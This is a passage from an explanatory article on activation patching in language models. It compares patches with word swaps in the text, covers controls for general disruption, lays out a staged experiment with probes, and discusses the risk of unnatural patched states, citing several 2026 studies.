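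### When a patch amounts to a word swap

Patches at the last word worked much better. For the pair "fright" and "fear", the share of completions with the new rhyme peaked at 96% in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B. Ma and Rui print one successful example for each of the five word pairs, and four of these examples come from layers 0 to 2. A state at such an early layer still depends mostly on the word itself, so overwriting it is close to replacing the word. We can learn from such a patch that the word matters, as we could by swapping the word in the text, but we learn little about later processing.

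Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) compared the two interventions directly in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They used mathematical solutions that had flawed reasoning but correct final answers, and that the model had wrongly graded as valid. They then raised the final answer by 1, either by replacing its tokens or by patching in the hidden states from a run with the wrong answer. The table shows how often the verdict flipped.

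| Model | Tokens replaced | All layers patched | Only the best probe layer patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The first two columns should nearly match because the text before the answer is the same in both runs, and patching every layer gives later tokens almost all the information they would get if the answer's tokens had changed. The rates differ by less than two points for the three Qwen models, but by 14 points for GPT-oss-20B. When Sun and colleagues patched GPT-oss-20B one layer at a time, the early layers also gave high flip rates. They attribute this result to the similarity with token replacement.

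Patching only one layer, the one where a probe best detected valid reasoning, flipped far fewer verdicts. So patching a single layer doesn't necessarily have a large effect, even if information is easy to read there. The layer may still matter, because later tokens can still get the original answer from the layers below the patch.

Sun and colleagues also applied a probe while the models reasoned about the solution. After they patched all layers, the probe's estimate that the solution was valid fell as the reasoning went on, instead of rising as it had before. The patch changed both the probe's estimate and the verdict, which is stronger evidence than a change in the estimate alone. The result does not explain why the models overlooked the flawed reasoning, since they should reject a solution with a wrong answer anyway.

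*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) makes a similar comparison with intermediate steps. Its problems are chains of invented facts, such as "The *r* of X is Y", and the model writes down each result before its final answer. The researchers worked out in advance which answer would follow if one step had a different result. They then either edited that step in the text or patched in the states from a run where the model had written the other result.

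In Qwen3-4B, text edits produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases and patches at layer 8 did so in 76.9%. Among matched cases, the model gave that answer only after the text edit in 111 and only after the patch in 14. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the model relies on its written steps. But a patch at layer 8 leaves the original result in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it, and the researchers had to shorten some patches because the two results had different lengths. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the patch is a weaker intervention than the text edit.

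The location of the effect is more informative, and a text edit could not have shown it. Patches worked in the early and middle layers and stopped working by layer 20 of 36. By that depth, the relevant information from the step had apparently already reached the later tokens.

### Controls on activations

Activation patches, like word swaps, need controls for general disruption. Ma and Rui replaced the last word's state with zeros or with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. In both controls, the model produced the new rhyme at rates near zero, with upper confidence limits of at most 17%. Measuring rhymes helps because general disruption would seldom produce a rhyme with "fear" in particular, whereas it could more easily switch a probe with only two labels to the expected one.

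Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also checked whether patching produced a specific predicted answer. It did in 76.9% of cases when they inserted the states at the right position, but in 11.3% when they inserted the same states at a random position, so most of the effect depends on position. As a positive control, they patched the underlying fact in the prompt, which succeeded 83% of the time. Patching after the model had answered never changed the answer, as expected.

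*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) used a wider set of controls. The experiment gave Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B multiple-choice questions from three datasets. Eliasof replaced one option with another text of the same token length, and copied only the replacement's states from a middle layer into the original prompt. The model then scored the full text of every original option and of the replacement. A positive margin meant the replacement had a higher average log probability per token than the best original option.

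The patch raised this margin by 3.7 on average, and the replacement became the top choice in about 10% of cases (95% interval 3% to 18%). The next table shows how much more the targeted patch raised the margin than each control did.

| Control | Advantage of the targeted patch | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of equal size | 3.7 | Any change of that size has the effect |
| States from an unrelated option | 3.5 | Any option's states have the effect |
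| Equal-sized patch in the context | 0.5 | The position doesn't matter |
| Equal-sized patch elsewhere outside the options | 0.6 | The position doesn't matter |

The confidence interval for this advantage lay above zero in 70 of 72 planned comparisons across models, datasets and types of replacement, but the size of the advantage varied greatly. Noise had almost no effect, which is strong evidence that the content of the patch matters. Patches in other positions must have raised the margin by roughly 3.1 or 3.2, most of the full effect. One possible reason is that the replacement's states make its text more probable wherever they appear in the prompt. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence about the role of the patch's content than about where the patch acted. The position control is the most important one for a study that aims to locate a cue.

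### From a word swap to the model's output

A researcher can combine the two kinds of patching by starting with a matched pair of texts and adding a question that makes the model judge the answer. For example, the clean text could be "What is the capital of South Carolina? It is Columbia. Is this answer correct?", and the corrupted text could name North Dakota instead. The output measure is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". The experiment then has four stages:

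1. Swap the state's name in the text and record both the probe's score at "Columbia" and the yes–no difference. If the second doesn't change, there is no effect on the output to locate.
2. Copy the states at "North Dakota" into the South Carolina run, one layer at a time, and record the score at "Columbia" again. The early layers should nearly reproduce the word swap. The depth at which the effect fades shows by when later tokens have taken up the name.
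3. Patch the tokens between the name and "Columbia", such as the question mark, to look for positions that pass the information on.
4. Patch the state that the probe reads at "Columbia", and measure the yes–no difference.

The probe's own score is useless at the last stage, because the patch sets it directly to its value in the other run. The output could change, but that still wouldn't show that the model uses the probe's direction, since the patch replaces thousands of numbers and the probe reads one combination of them. To test that direction alone, the researcher can change the state *h* just enough to move the probe's score from *s* to its value in the other run, $s_{\text{new}}$:

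$$h' = h + \frac{s_{\text{new}} - s}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

Here *w* is the probe's vector of weights. A good control moves the state equally far in a random direction perpendicular to *w*, which leaves the probe's score unchanged. If the change along *w* affects the yes–no difference and the control doesn't, the model's output probably depends on something along the probe's direction. The probes in the hallucination study take the output of one attention or MLP step as input, so the researcher would have to make these changes to that output.

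If patching at "Columbia" leaves the output unchanged, the model may be getting the state's name directly from the question, as with "fright" in the couplets. The researcher could repeat the patch with attention knockout stopping the tokens after "Columbia" from attending to the name. Patching in the opposite direction, from South Carolina into North Dakota, would test whether the activation at "Columbia" is enough to restore "Yes".

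Patching is unlikely to account for the whole effect. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly changes the prompt, keeps the response fixed, and patches tokens that an attribution method marked as important. Patching two groups of these tokens together recovered only 16.2% of the effect in Gemma-4-E4B-it and 19.3% in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The patched states mattered, but most of the effect depended on other states or on changes to many states together.

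### States the model would never produce

After a word swap, every hidden state comes from an ordinary run on real text, even if the text is odd. Activation patching may combine states that no text would produce together. For example, a state copied from the North Dakota run comes from real text, but the patched run puts it alongside states from a question about South Carolina. Changing a state along a single direction is riskier, because the changed state itself may not occur for any text.

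*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that such departures are common across many kinds of intervention. They can activate hidden circuits, parts of the network that play no role on normal inputs. A patch might then produce the predicted answer through one of these circuits, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the patched state normally has this effect.

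*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts that Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a few directions can succeed through a normally dormant pathway, and that Wu and colleagues questioned how common this is in practice. To test methods for detecting the problem, the study adds pathways to a pretrained model that have no effect on the benchmark prompts, so it is known which successful patches are misleading. The study also cites evidence that patching estimates include interactions between components, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. Swapping similar words should keep that distance small.

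A researcher can check for unusual states by measuring how far each one lies from those in normal runs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' responses, uses the Mahalanobis distance

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

where *a* is the patched activation, *μ* the average activation in normal runs and Σ their covariance, which describes how the numbers vary together. The library flags an activation when *D* exceeds 2. It treats the departure as harmless if the patch produces less than a tenth of the original difference between the runs, and as a possible spurious effect otherwise.

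The right threshold depends on the number of dimensions in the activation, because *D* normally grows with it. If normal activations follow a bell curve in 4,096 dimensions, their typical distance is about 64, so an unscaled threshold of 2 would flag nearly all of them. Comparing the patched activation's *D* with those of unpatched activations from held-out texts avoids this problem. The check still examines each activation separately, so it can miss an abnormal combination of activations that each look normal.
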